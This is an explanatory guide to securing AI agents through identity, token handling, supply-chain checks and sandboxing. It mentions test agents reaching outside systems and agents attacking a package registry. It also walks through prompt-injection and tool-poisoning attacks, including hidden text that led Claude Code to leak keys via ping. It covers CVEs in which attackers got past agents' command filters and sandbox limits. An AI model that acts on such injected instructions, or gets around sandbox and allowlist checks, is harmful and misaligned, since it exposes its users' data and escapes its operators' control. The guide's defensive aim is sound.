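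The company should first remove the right to approve payments, because that works in both cases. Someone else then has to approve every payment, which brings back some of the friction that the broad access removed.

### From registration to a checked call

The Australian Signals Directorate advises developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates, and to keep a registry of these identities and their roles. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry. Operators should also regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, which can reveal a forgotten pilot project that still has access to the mailbox.

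Software can do much of this work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across systems. Removing an agent's identity is easy to neglect because there is no employee departure to prompt it.

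Next, the owner lists the operations each task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to do this when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. In the redesign, only the drafting agent still chooses its own steps, which avoids most of this difficulty. The owner can run that agent on a few weeks of old mail in a test copy of the systems and note which operations it uses. An agent may use an operation only because it is available, so the owner should also try removing each one to see whether the task still works. If a rare case later needs an operation that isn't on the list, the agent stops and a clerk takes over.

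NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may get around them by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a credential that someone left behind. The company therefore has to clean up old passwords and keys throughout its systems, including those the agent was never supposed to see.

The agent also needs credentials that expire quickly. Many prototypes use an API key, a fixed string that gives a program access to a service. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and it often allows far more than one task requires. If an attacker finds a permanent key in a month-old log file, it still works, whereas a token with a ten-minute lifetime would have expired.

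An attacker who copies a token within those ten minutes can still use it, unless the system ties the token to its holder. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the program signs each request with a private key, and the receiving system checks the signature against the public key linked to the token. Someone who has copied only the token can't produce a valid signature.

None of this helps if an attacker steals the key that the company or its cloud provider uses to sign tokens, because the attacker can then issue new tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen commercial key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

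The model doesn't need to see any credentials. It writes a tool call with the order number, and ordinary code adds the token before sending the request. If the token were in the context, a prompt injection could cause the model to include it in a reply, and the trace would store a copy. Users can also put secrets in the context. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more information, and NIST warns that an agent could use it to request a password. The MCP specification advises against using elicitation for sensitive information, but developers have to enforce that.

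Finally, the receiving system should check authorisation again for every call. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company's customer support agent gets broad access when it starts and relies on stored authorisation decisions afterwards. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can therefore call account-management functions that should have required a new check. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

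With fresh checks, a policy service compares each request with the current permissions. If the accounts department suspends a supplier at 11:00, a payment run that began at 10:55 can no longer propose a payment to that supplier. Each check adds a short delay, and calls have to stop when the policy service is unavailable. The service also has to check the arguments of a call, such as the amount, as well as whether the agent may use the tool.

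### Delegated access with OAuth

OAuth is a widely used standard for granting a program limited access without giving it a password. Booth and colleagues note that it is MCP's main way of authorising agents. A clerk at the hypothetical company might want the drafting agent to help with one supplier's unusual email.

1. The company has already registered the agent's program with its authorisation server, the system that issues tokens.
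2. The program sends the clerk's browser to that server with a list of the permissions it wants.
3. The clerk logs in on the server's own page, reads the list and approves it. The agent never receives her password.
4. The server sends the program a one-time code. The program proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The program attaches the token to its requests. The order database checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, whether it is meant for this database and what it permits.
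6. When the token expires, the program has to obtain another one, and the server can refuse.

A program that works without a clerk, such as the one that proposes routine payments, skips steps 2 and 3 and requests a token in its own name.

OAuth permissions can be broad. A traditional permission such as "read orders" covers every supplier's orders. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the program request narrower access, such as to one supplier's orders, but the order database must be able to enforce that limit.

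Asking the clerk for approval too often also weakens the protection. If she had to review a request for each of the 200 unusual emails a day, she would soon approve requests without reading them. NIST compares this to attacks that send someone so many login prompts that they eventually accept one. The company can approve the drafting agent's standard permissions in advance and ask the clerk only about exceptions.

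### How rights pass from one agent to another

Suppose the company later adds a search agent that finds records for other agents. The clerk lets the drafting agent read only supplier A's records, but the search agent may read every supplier's. A hostile email from A causes the drafting agent to ask the search agent for supplier B's prices. The order database accepts the search agent's valid token and returns them, so the search agent has acted as a confused deputy for the drafting agent.

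*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by Permit.io, explains that simple delegation fails in a chain of services because the last service often receives only the credential of the agent that called it, without the original user's limits. Permit.io sells access control, but the problem follows directly from how ordinary tokens work.

To prevent this, a handover must never add rights. If the request carries both the clerk's original permission and the search agent's identity, the database can limit access to what both are allowed to see, which is supplier A, and refuse to return B's prices. The Transaction Tokens specification is meant to carry such information along a chain of calls. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises giving each delegation an expiry time, recording the chain of grants, and prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

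The agents also have to verify who is sending them messages. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends mutual TLS for calls between agents and to services. It extends the protection that browsers use for websites. Both ends prove their identity with certificates, and the connection encrypts what they send. This keeps an attacker from posing as the drafting agent.

Mutual TLS doesn't ensure non-repudiation, although the guidance also presents it as a way to do so. Once connected, both ends protect messages with shared keys, so a stored message doesn't prove to an auditor which side wrote it. For an important instruction, the sender should add a digital signature made with a key that only it holds. The message also needs a timestamp or a unique number, or an attacker could record a valid payment proposal and send it again.

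A valid signature shows which program sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not why the program sent it. If an injection makes the drafting agent request B's prices, the agent's program still signs the request. Li and colleagues call this a hijacked authorised agent. It passes authentication because its credentials are genuine, and it passes authorisation if its permissions cover the harmful action. Checking that the agent's code is unmodified doesn't help either, because the injection changes the agent's context, not its code.

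Li and colleagues propose checking an agent's behaviour against the limits of its task, such as which files, network addresses and tools it may use. Their system detected all four types of attack they implemented on a supercomputing system. Checking the limits alone detected only 75%, and the system caught the rest by matching patterns of known injections. A new injection may not match those patterns, so the detection rate in practice could be lower. An agent that receives a signed message from another agent should therefore treat the message as a request and check whether the original user could have authorised it.

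### What NIST has settled so far

No finished standard yet covers all of this for agents. From February to April 2026, NIST sought comments on a concept paper about how existing identity standards could apply to agents inside companies, and received more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, though more favoured adapting them. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises replies to a separate NIST request, found agreement that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

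In September, NIST and CISA published final guidance on protecting tokens. It covers many kinds of cloud system and offers only high-level considerations for AI, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*.

The most specific result so far is a set of ten principles from October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and it must not be able to alter the record of its actions. To prevent confused-deputy attacks, NIST combines delegation, least privilege and access decisions based on fixed rules outside the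 model.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to demonstrate working systems in its laboratory and then publish a practice guide, but the demonstration was still at the planning stage in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".)

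Several questions in the concept paper matter to the invoice company and still lack a tested answer, including how to set permissions when an agent combines records that are harmless separately but reveal something confidential together, and how to prove that a person authorised a particular action by an agent. The paper also left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so it gives the company no way to recognise a supplier's agent. The company can treat that agent's emails like any other outside email.

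Companies have little reason to wait for the practice guide. NIST points out that they can already issue short-lived tokens restricted to a specific task and receiving system. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST's agent initiatives aren't binding, but its frameworks often influence procurement rules and regulators' expectations, especially in finance.

### The invoice agent's permissions before and after

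In this hypothetical example, the original agent used one account for everything. Its payment tool could only propose payments, but the account had the payment system's standard accounting role, which could also release them. An attacker who stole the account's key could have released a payment without using the tool.

| Operation | Before: one account | After: separate identities |
|---|---|---|
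| Read the mailbox | All messages | The sorting program reads new messages, and the drafting agent reads one per run |
| Read orders | All suppliers | The payment program reads the order named on an invoice, and the drafting agent reads one supplier's orders |
| Change orders | Allowed, though no task needed it | No program |
| Keep supplier records | The agent reads and rewrites free-text notes | Code adds dates, amounts and sources, and the drafting agent can only read one supplier's records |
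| Set bank details | The agent edits them in its notes | Accounts staff edit the register, and the payment program can only read it |
| Send email | Any text to any address | The reply program sends eight standard texts to registered addresses, and a clerk sends approved drafts |
| Propose a payment | Allowed | The payment program, or a clerk for unusual invoices |
| Release a payment | Allowed by the account, though not offered by the tool | A clerk who neither proposed the payment nor edited the supplier's bank details |
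| Prove identity | One permanent key in a settings file | A separate identity for each program, with tokens that last ten minutes |

The payment system has to enforce the separation between proposing and releasing payments. It records the identity behind each proposal and rejects a release from the same identity. An instruction to the agent would not be enough, because a prompt injection could override it and someone who stole the agent's key could use the payment system without going through the agent.

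The same rule applies to staff. When a clerk enters an unusual invoice by hand, the clerk is proposing a payment and may have read a misleading draft, so a colleague has to release it. If the person who edited the bank details can't release the payment, it is also harder for an attacker to profit from one clerk's stolen login. These rules may delay some payments in a small accounts department when people are away.

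The payment program now has few permissions, but all the code inside it shares them. If a developer adds a malicious package to that program, the package can read the bank register and propose payments with a valid token.

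## Checking the tools, packages and platforms the agent is built from

The company's developers wrote only a small part of the code in the payment program. The rest comes from packages, bundles of ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Most packages install other packages. All these packages, together with the tools, platforms and models that others supply, make up the agent's supply chain.

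### What an agent adds to the ordinary supply chain

All software depends on packages, but an agent also depends on text written by others. The model reads the description of every tool it can use, and many developers add skills, which are shared folders of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. OWASP (2026) warns that skills run with the agent's full privileges and come from registries with few ways to check who made them. Adversa AI, a security vendor, argues that two kinds of defence can miss hostile instructions in a skill. Package checks look for malicious code, and injection defences look for hostile text that arrives while the agent is running, but a skill's instructions are text that the developer has already installed.

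Most shared skills are probably harmless. *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile* cites a study of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. But attackers can publish malicious ones in bulk. The same article describes a January campaign that published 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts.

Parts of an agent can also change without the company installing anything. Whoever runs a remote MCP server can change its code or tool descriptions after the company approves it. A company that runs a downloaded model avoids silent updates to the model but has to trust the file. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* notes that model files can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, and that many repositories give little assurance of where a model came from.

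Agent frameworks also change unusually fast. Seven of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks release updates at least daily, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The fastest averaged a release every eight hours, so reviewing every release would mean almost 1,100 reviews a year for that one component.

### How tool poisoning works

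An attacker can poison a tool through its description or its code. The description enters the model's context before the model chooses a tool, so a poisoned description can affect a run even if the agent never calls the tool. For example, the description of a currency converter could contain an instruction to include a supplier's bank details whenever the model looks up an order. A developer who sees only the tool's name on a settings page would not notice this instruction.

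A tool's description can also mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker can get a tool used more by praising it in its description. It also describes squatting, in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name. Coding assistants create a related risk because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a package under the invented name and wait for developers to install it. Willison notes that this is called "slopsquatting".

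Hostile code inside a tool never enters the model's context. The tool can do something extra with the data it receives even when its description is accurate and the model calls it correctly.

### postmark-mcp: one line that copied every email

The owner of Postmark, a service for sending email from software, maintains an official MCP server for it on GitHub. In September 2025, a developer unconnected with Postmark published a copy on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Koi, the security firm that discovered the theft, reports that 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added a line that blind-copied every email to the developer's address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, confirms the version and the method.

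The model had no way to detect this. It gave the tool a recipient and a message, the tool added a second recipient, and the model received a normal result. A trace of the agent's calls would have looked normal too. The extra address appeared only in the email logs.

The reported dates suggest that the tool had about two days to earn its users' trust before it turned malicious, not the months that Koi implies. The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September. Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day is also weak. Koi assumed 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them by organisations actively using the tool, but The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also has a commercial interest, because it sells a service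 that detects such packages.

The case still shows that a clean first version is weak evidence that later ones are safe. Checking the publisher would have helped more, because the npm account belonged to an individual, not to Postmark. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but that did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

### mcp-remote: an honest tool with a serious flaw

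Some components are dangerous even though their developers meant no harm. For example, CVE-2025-6514 is a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to MCP servers on other machines. Help Net Security describes it as a remote code execution flaw, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, and reports that hundreds of thousands of developers use the software. The flaw's severity score was 9.6 out of 10.

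An attacker who can run commands on the agent's machine doesn't need to deceive the model, so a model that resists every prompt injection doesn't stop the attack. Users of postmark-mcp were safer staying on an old version, but users of a vulnerable version of mcp-remote needed to update to a corrected one.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Agent frameworks such as CrewAI and DSPy depend on it, so a company may have LiteLLM installed without having chosen it. In March 2026, attackers reached it through Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for vulnerabilities. The first three steps below come from Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The fourth is the explanation LiteLLM's founders consider most likely (Dholakia and Jaff, *Security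 Townhall Updates*, 2026).

1. In late February, attackers exploited a mistake in Trivy's automated build process and obtained an access token.
2. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the incident and replaced its credentials, but missed some that still worked.
3. On 19 March, the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on its GitHub add-on to malicious code.
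4. LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy without specifying a version. Every step of the process shared one environment, which also held the permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The malicious scanner could therefore read them.
5. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

Both versions searched for cloud credentials, access keys and database passwords, and sent them to the attackers. One did so only when a program loaded LiteLLM's server component. The other ran whenever Python started, including during installation, so a company could lose its credentials without using the package. The malicious code was not in the source code on GitHub, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), so reviewing that source would not have revealed it.

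The discovery was partly luck. According to FutureSearch, an engineer's code editor started an MCP server, which automatically installed LiteLLM six minutes after the second upload. A bug made the malware keep launching copies of itself, which froze the engineer's laptop and led him to investigate. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

#### How long it lasted and how far it spread

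Help Net Security gives the widely repeated figures of three hours of exposure and nearly 47,000 downloads, which appear to combine two incompatible accounts. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM also puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads.

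PyPI's figures deserve the most weight because it runs the registry and received the reports. They work out to about 780 downloads a minute, reasonably close to the 1,020 that FutureSearch measured. Neither count measures how many organisations the attack affected, because one company's automated builds can download a package many times.

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest. Similarly, FutureSearch found that 88% of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions.

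#### Who or what carried it out

In their first-hand accounts, LiteLLM and PyPI describe malware that steals credentials, and LiteLLM's maintainers trace the attack to Trivy without naming an attacker. These accounts don't support two claims in Help Net Security's summary of an OWASP report. The summary attributes the attack to hackerbot-claw, an autonomous bot that supposedly needed no human direction after launch, and says that anyone who installed the update also received the bot.

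Aqua Security considers it plausible that TeamPCP, a group linked to ransomware and data theft, was responsible for the Trivy attack, because the malware was labelled with the group's name and resembled its earlier tools. It warns, however, that the label could have been planted to mislead. Akamai (2026) links the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to the same attacker.

An alert dated 1 March in Openwall (2026) confirms that a bot called hackerbot-claw was running an autonomous campaign to exploit insecure build processes on GitHub. The method and timing match the first step of the attack on Trivy, so the bot may have obtained the original token. Its role in the later steps is unproven, because the alert came out three weeks before the LiteLLM attack and can't show who carried it out.

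An autonomous attack on a package registry is plausible. Willison links to a 2026 report by Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. For a company that installs packages, the speed of the attack matters more than whether a person or a program uploaded the malicious version, because a reviewer has the same few hours to react either way.

### What advisory counts can tell a buyer

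A company choosing a framework may want to compare security records. Help Net Security reports OWASP's counts of security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) for the five projects with the most advisories.

| Project | What it is | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | Agent framework | 15 |
| Dify | Platform for building agents | 13 |
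| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 |

Advisory counts don't measure how dangerous a project is, so n8n's higher count doesn't show that it is five times as dangerous as Roo-Code. An advisory appears only after someone finds a flaw, reports it and persuades the project to publish it. Popular projects attract more researchers, and a platform with many connectors gives them more code to examine. A project with no advisories may be secure, but it may also have few users or fix its flaws without telling anyone.

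The count also gives a minor flaw the same weight as one that exposes every stored password. It is more useful to read the advisories and check how long the project took to fix each flaw, whether similar mistakes recur, and whether the company would use the affected feature. Fifty-seven flaws fixed promptly can be a better sign than two left unfixed for months, but they still mean more work, because someone has to read each advisory and install the fix.

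### Finding out what the company is running

None of these checks work on a component the company doesn't know it has, so the inventory should start with the agents themselves, including those that staff built without telling the security team. Help Net Security cites IBM data showing that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting such unapproved AI.

Unregistered agents leave traces in several places. The low-code platform's administrator can list every agent staff have built on it. The authorisation server records which programs have permission to read someone's mailbox. Network logs show which computers contact model providers, and expense claims show who pays those providers. Koi points out that MCP servers on staff computers rarely appear in a company's software lists, so they need a separate search. The owner compares the results with the agent registry, then registers each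 missing agent or shuts it down.

For each agent, the company then needs a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of every component and its version, including packages that other packages installed. LiteLLM's maintainers warned that people could have received the malicious versions through an agent framework or an MCP server. A company with a bill of materials could have searched all its systems for "litellm 1.82.8" in minutes instead of having to inspect each machine.

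A standard bill of materials covers code. An agent's owner should also list the model version, the developers' instructions, skills, remote servers and the exact text of each tool description, because changing any of these can change what the agent does.

### Approving a component and fixing its version

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly checking that these are still secure. Approval should begin with checking who published the tool. A developer can do this by following the link to the package from the supplier's own website, which would have prevented them from installing the fake postmark-mcp.

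But software from a trustworthy publisher can still be compromised. Willison describes a survey by Filippo Valsorda of 18 open-source compromises from 2024 and 2025. Only three involved a project handing control to someone who turned out to be untrustworthy. Most of the others began with phishing, stolen credentials or insecure build processes, so the maintainers were victims too.

The company therefore pins each approved component, which means fixing its exact version and not accepting another automatically. A version number alone is a weak pin because someone may be able to change what it refers to, as the attackers did with Trivy's version labels. GitHub displayed "Immutable" badges beside the altered labels. A hash is a stronger pin because it is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint.

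For Python packages, a lock file records the version and hash of everything the program installs. PyPI stresses that a plain list of versions, which some tools produce, is not a lock file. If a downloaded file doesn't match its recorded hash, the installation stops. LiteLLM's official server image used pinned packages and was not affected by the attack.

A matching hash means that a file hasn't changed since it was approved, but the file may already have been unsafe at that point. A developer who created a lock file during the LiteLLM attack could have pinned the malicious version, and every later build would have installed it.

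Tool descriptions need the same treatment as code. Before approval, a second person checks each one for orders to the agent, mentions of other tools, praise for the tool and requests for data the tool doesn't need. The Australian Signals Directorate advises writing all descriptions in a consistent format without persuasive language. After approval, the agent's program stores a hash of the description and checks the server's version against it at each connection. If the description has changed, the tool stays off until someone approves the change.

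The company can also write its own tool descriptions and show the model only those, which keeps the server's descriptions out of the context but not its results. Neither measure detects changes to the remote server's code. For a tool that handles confidential data, the company can run a pinned copy on its own machines if the supplier allows it. Otherwise, it has to rely on the supplier and limit what the agent sends.

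### How long to wait before updating

Pinned components become outdated, so the company needs a rule for when to update them. A popular one is the dependency cooldown, where the installer ignores any release younger than a set age. PyPI uses three days as its example. That would have been long enough to avoid the malicious releases of LiteLLM and telnyx, a package the registry quarantined 3 hours and 42 minutes after attackers uploaded a malicious version. According to Willison, the main installers for Python and JavaScript all supported some form of cooldown by April 2026.

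A three-day delay would not have been enough for postmark-mcp, because its malicious version appeared on 17 September and OSV didn't publish a record of it until 26 September. A two-week delay would have covered all three cases, but three is a small sample, and it can't include attacks that nobody has discovered.

A cooldown also relies on someone else finding the problem first. If every company waited, fewer people would run new code, and its flaws might take longer to find. Security researchers who scan new packages reduce this problem because they can find flaws without waiting for victims, though the engineer who raised the alarm in the LiteLLM case was a victim.

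The more serious objection is that updates also carry security fixes. A company that waited two weeks to fix a flaw like the one in mcp-remote would give attackers that time to exploit a published weakness. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default.

That exception needs care because an attacker can describe any release as an urgent fix. The company can require an advisory from a source other than the release itself, then check whether the flaw affects a feature it uses. If it does, a developer reads what changed and installs the fix the same day; otherwise, the update can wait. In an emergency, switching the component off for a few hours may be safer than running it with a known flaw or installing an unexamined update.

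### The invoice agent's components

The table applies these rules to the redesigned invoice system. All of its details are hypothetical.

| Component | Who can change it | What the company fixes or checks | When a new version goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages in the payment program | Their publishers, or anyone who steals their credentials | Versions and hashes in a lock file | Monthly, if the release is at least two weeks old |
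| LiteLLM in the sorting program and the drafting agent | Its maintainers, or anyone who steals their credentials | Version and hash, and a matching release on GitHub | Monthly, if the release is at least two weeks old |
| The drafting agent's framework | Its developers, sometimes daily | Version and hash, with unused connectors removed | Monthly, after tests on old mail |
| The order system's MCP server | The order system's supplier | Hashes of the tool descriptions | After a second person approves the new text |
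| The hosted model | The model provider | A dated version, if the provider offers one | After the company repeats its tests |
| Instructions and standard replies | The company's developers | Every edit recorded, with a second person's approval | After tests on old mail |
| Tools that build and scan the programs | Their makers | Full hashes, and no access to publishing credentials | Monthly, if the release is at least two weeks old |

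Security fixes follow the faster route. Any other change to the list, such as a new package or tool, needs fresh approval from the agent's owner.

If the company had rebuilt the sorting program on 24 March without a lock file and installed the malicious LiteLLM, the malware could have stolen the program's mailbox token and its key for the model provider. The token would have expired within ten minutes, but malware that kept running could have stolen the next one. The malware would not have reached the register of bank accounts, because the payment program has separate credentials and doesn't need LiteLLM, as it doesn't use a model.

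This protection fails if the company builds both programs in one environment that holds the credentials for both, the mistake that exposed LiteLLM's own publishing credentials. The company therefore builds them separately. It also removes packages the payment program doesn't need, since a program that compares order numbers and amounts needs very few.

Any package that remains could still turn malicious and pass every check for a while. The damage it could do in that time depends on which files the payment program can read and which network addresses it can reach.

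## Isolating code execution, network access and memory

A malicious package in the payment program can use everything that program can reach, and so can an attacker who hijacks the model and uses it to run commands. Isolation limits what the program can reach. The owner has to design the isolation on the assumption that an attacker already controls the model's output, because a boundary that depends on the model behaving as intended fails when the model is hijacked.

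*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from universities and companies including Google and Nvidia, describes what such a boundary needs. A few trusted parts enforce the rules: the operating system, the sandbox, the written policy, and a reference monitor, which permits or refuses each action according to that policy. The monitor has to check every route to an action, a condition called complete mediation, because blocking web access achieves little if the agent can send the same data by email. The agent must not be able to change the monitor or the policy. The paper treats the model as a possible attacker of these trusted parts, so they have to withstand deliberate misuse.

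### Four kinds of sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses running code can reach. A program opens a file or a network connection by making a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes run on a host machine and differ mainly in how much of its kernel the code inside them can reach.

Process restrictions are the lightest form of isolation. The host's kernel runs the program but blocks certain files, system calls or network connections. *Sandlock* (2026) builds such a sandbox from standard Linux features, without administrator rights, and is designed to start it in under 10 milliseconds. It suits agents that run many short pieces of code, where setting up a container or virtual machine could take more work than running the code.

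A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network, but still uses the host's kernel. One kernel bug therefore affects every container on the machine, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out.

A user-space kernel such as gVisor is an ordinary program that intercepts system calls and handles them itself, so the code running inside it has much less contact with the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) measured the slowdown in a healthcare deployment, where gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection and made reading files 20–40% slower. The agents waited 500–3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so users would hardly notice the added delay.

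A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that separates the microVM from the host. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that Amazon runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, but cautions that any sandbox's security depends on its implementation and on the attacker it has to stop.

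| Kind | What it shares with the host | Main cost | When it is usually enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, except what the rules block | Writing exact rules | Short runs of code the company has reviewed |
| Container | The kernel | Building and updating images | The company's own programs, on a host with current security fixes |
| User-space kernel | A small part of the kernel | Slower file access, and some tools fail | An agent that runs commands but mostly waits for the model |
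| MicroVM | The hardware and the virtual machine monitor | A separate kernel to run and update | Files from strangers, or code the model has written |

A sandbox's type only partly indicates how strong it is. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) ran the same data analysis in five products with default settings. They counted the different system calls each product made to the host and checked how many of 14 kernel features linked to past attacks the code inside could reach.

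| Product | Kind | Different host system calls | Features reachable, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 12 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 11 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 11 |

The system calls separate the three kinds clearly, but the reachable features don't. Code that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and in a microVM the feature may belong to the guest's own kernel. An owner would still want to know that arrakis scored worst partly because its default setup exposes the host's virtualisation interface to the code inside. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall, and consider the version each product ships the most important difference for a buyer. The self-hosted edition of E2B had used the same default version of Firecracker for 399 days, and a fix in Firecracker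 doesn't protect a product's users until the product includes it.

### Outbound network limits

A program that only converts files needs no network access. Most others need access only to a short list of approved destinations, with everything else blocked. A proxy, a separate program that all outbound traffic must pass through, can enforce the list. Anthropic's sandbox software, for example, filters traffic by domain.

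Approving a domain allows traffic to every account on it. The sorting program in the hypothetical invoice system has to contact its model provider, which serves many other customers at the same address. A malicious package could use an attacker's key to upload order data to the attacker's account with that provider, and a filter that checks only the domain would allow it. The proxy can prevent this by removing any key from the request and adding the company's own. The sandbox then doesn't need to hold the company's key, so code running there can't steal it. EchoLeak exploited a similar gap, using an approved Microsoft address that would fetch pages from other addresses.

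Data can also leave before a connection opens. To connect to a machine by name, a computer first looks up the name, and that request can reach a server run by the name's owner, along with any data written into the name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which hidden text in a file led the agent to read secret keys and include them in an address for `ping`, a command that tests connections. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but by mistake it ran `ping` without asking. The sandbox should therefore look up only approved names.

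Shared services inside the company need limits too. In 2026, AI developers' own test agents reached outside systems because their test environments were misconfigured. In one case, a shared package service made the outside requests for them. If the company's sandboxes install software through such a service, it needs its own list of approved destinations.

### Four flaws in agents' command and sandbox limits

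MS-Agent is an open-source framework whose shell tool lets a model run operating system commands. The tool checked each command against a list of forbidden patterns meant to block dangerous ones. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) reports that an attacker could use prompt injection to get past the list and run any command with the agent's privileges (CVE-2026-2256). The same command can be written in many ways, so nobody can list every harmful version. CERT/CC calls such filtering "inherently fragile" and recommends stronger isolation and a strict list of permitted commands. CERT/CC had received neither a patch nor a statement from the vendor when it published the note in March 2026.

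A list of permitted commands is safer but not sufficient, as a flaw in the code editor Cursor shows. Cursor's agent could run commands on the list without asking the user. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-22708*, some commands built into the shell also ran without approval, although they weren't on the list. An attacker could use them to change environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start, and so make a permitted command do something the user had never approved. Help Net Security notes that the list helped the attacker by automatically approving the command the attack needed. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) classes the flaw as external control of a system or configuration setting. Cursor fixed it in version 2.3. A developer can avoid the same mistake by starting every command with a fresh set of variables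 that the agent can't change.

OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer, was supposed to write only inside the folder where the user started it. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes a bug in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 that could make Codex treat a folder named by the model as the permitted one, so the model's output could change where Codex was allowed to write. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), the separate block on network access still worked, which is a good reason to enforce file and network limits independently. OpenAI's fix bases the permitted folder on where the user started the session.

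A year later, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) disclosed a related flaw, since corrected. Codex trusted configuration files too readily, so opening a malicious folder could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. Sandbox settings have to come from a source that neither the model nor the files it works on can change.

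### What agents can borrow from operating systems

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, argue that agents need the kind of protection operating systems have long used to run programs for users they can't trust. In their analogy, the model is the untrusted user, and the runtime (the ordinary code around the model) is the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, skills to programs, the context to working memory, and the agent's files to disk storage. A kernel enforces its rules however users behave, and the runtime should do the same whatever the model outputs.

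The researchers tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents, mostly with default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose assistant, and 11 worked against NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. Seven worked against IronClaw, which is designed for security, and seven against Nanobot, which is designed to be small. Some attacks didn't apply to IronClaw and Nanobot because those agents lacked the necessary features.

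Sandboxing protected the host fairly well. NemoClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot all blocked attempts to rewrite the agent's code and to steal stored credentials. But on all four agents, one user could obtain another user's data, and an attacker could make the agent send a message to a stranger. A sandbox around the whole agent doesn't separate its users from one another. Pirch and colleagues found that none of the agents deliberately isolated one task from another. They propose giving each tool call a context with only the data it needs, much as an operating system gives each process its own memory.

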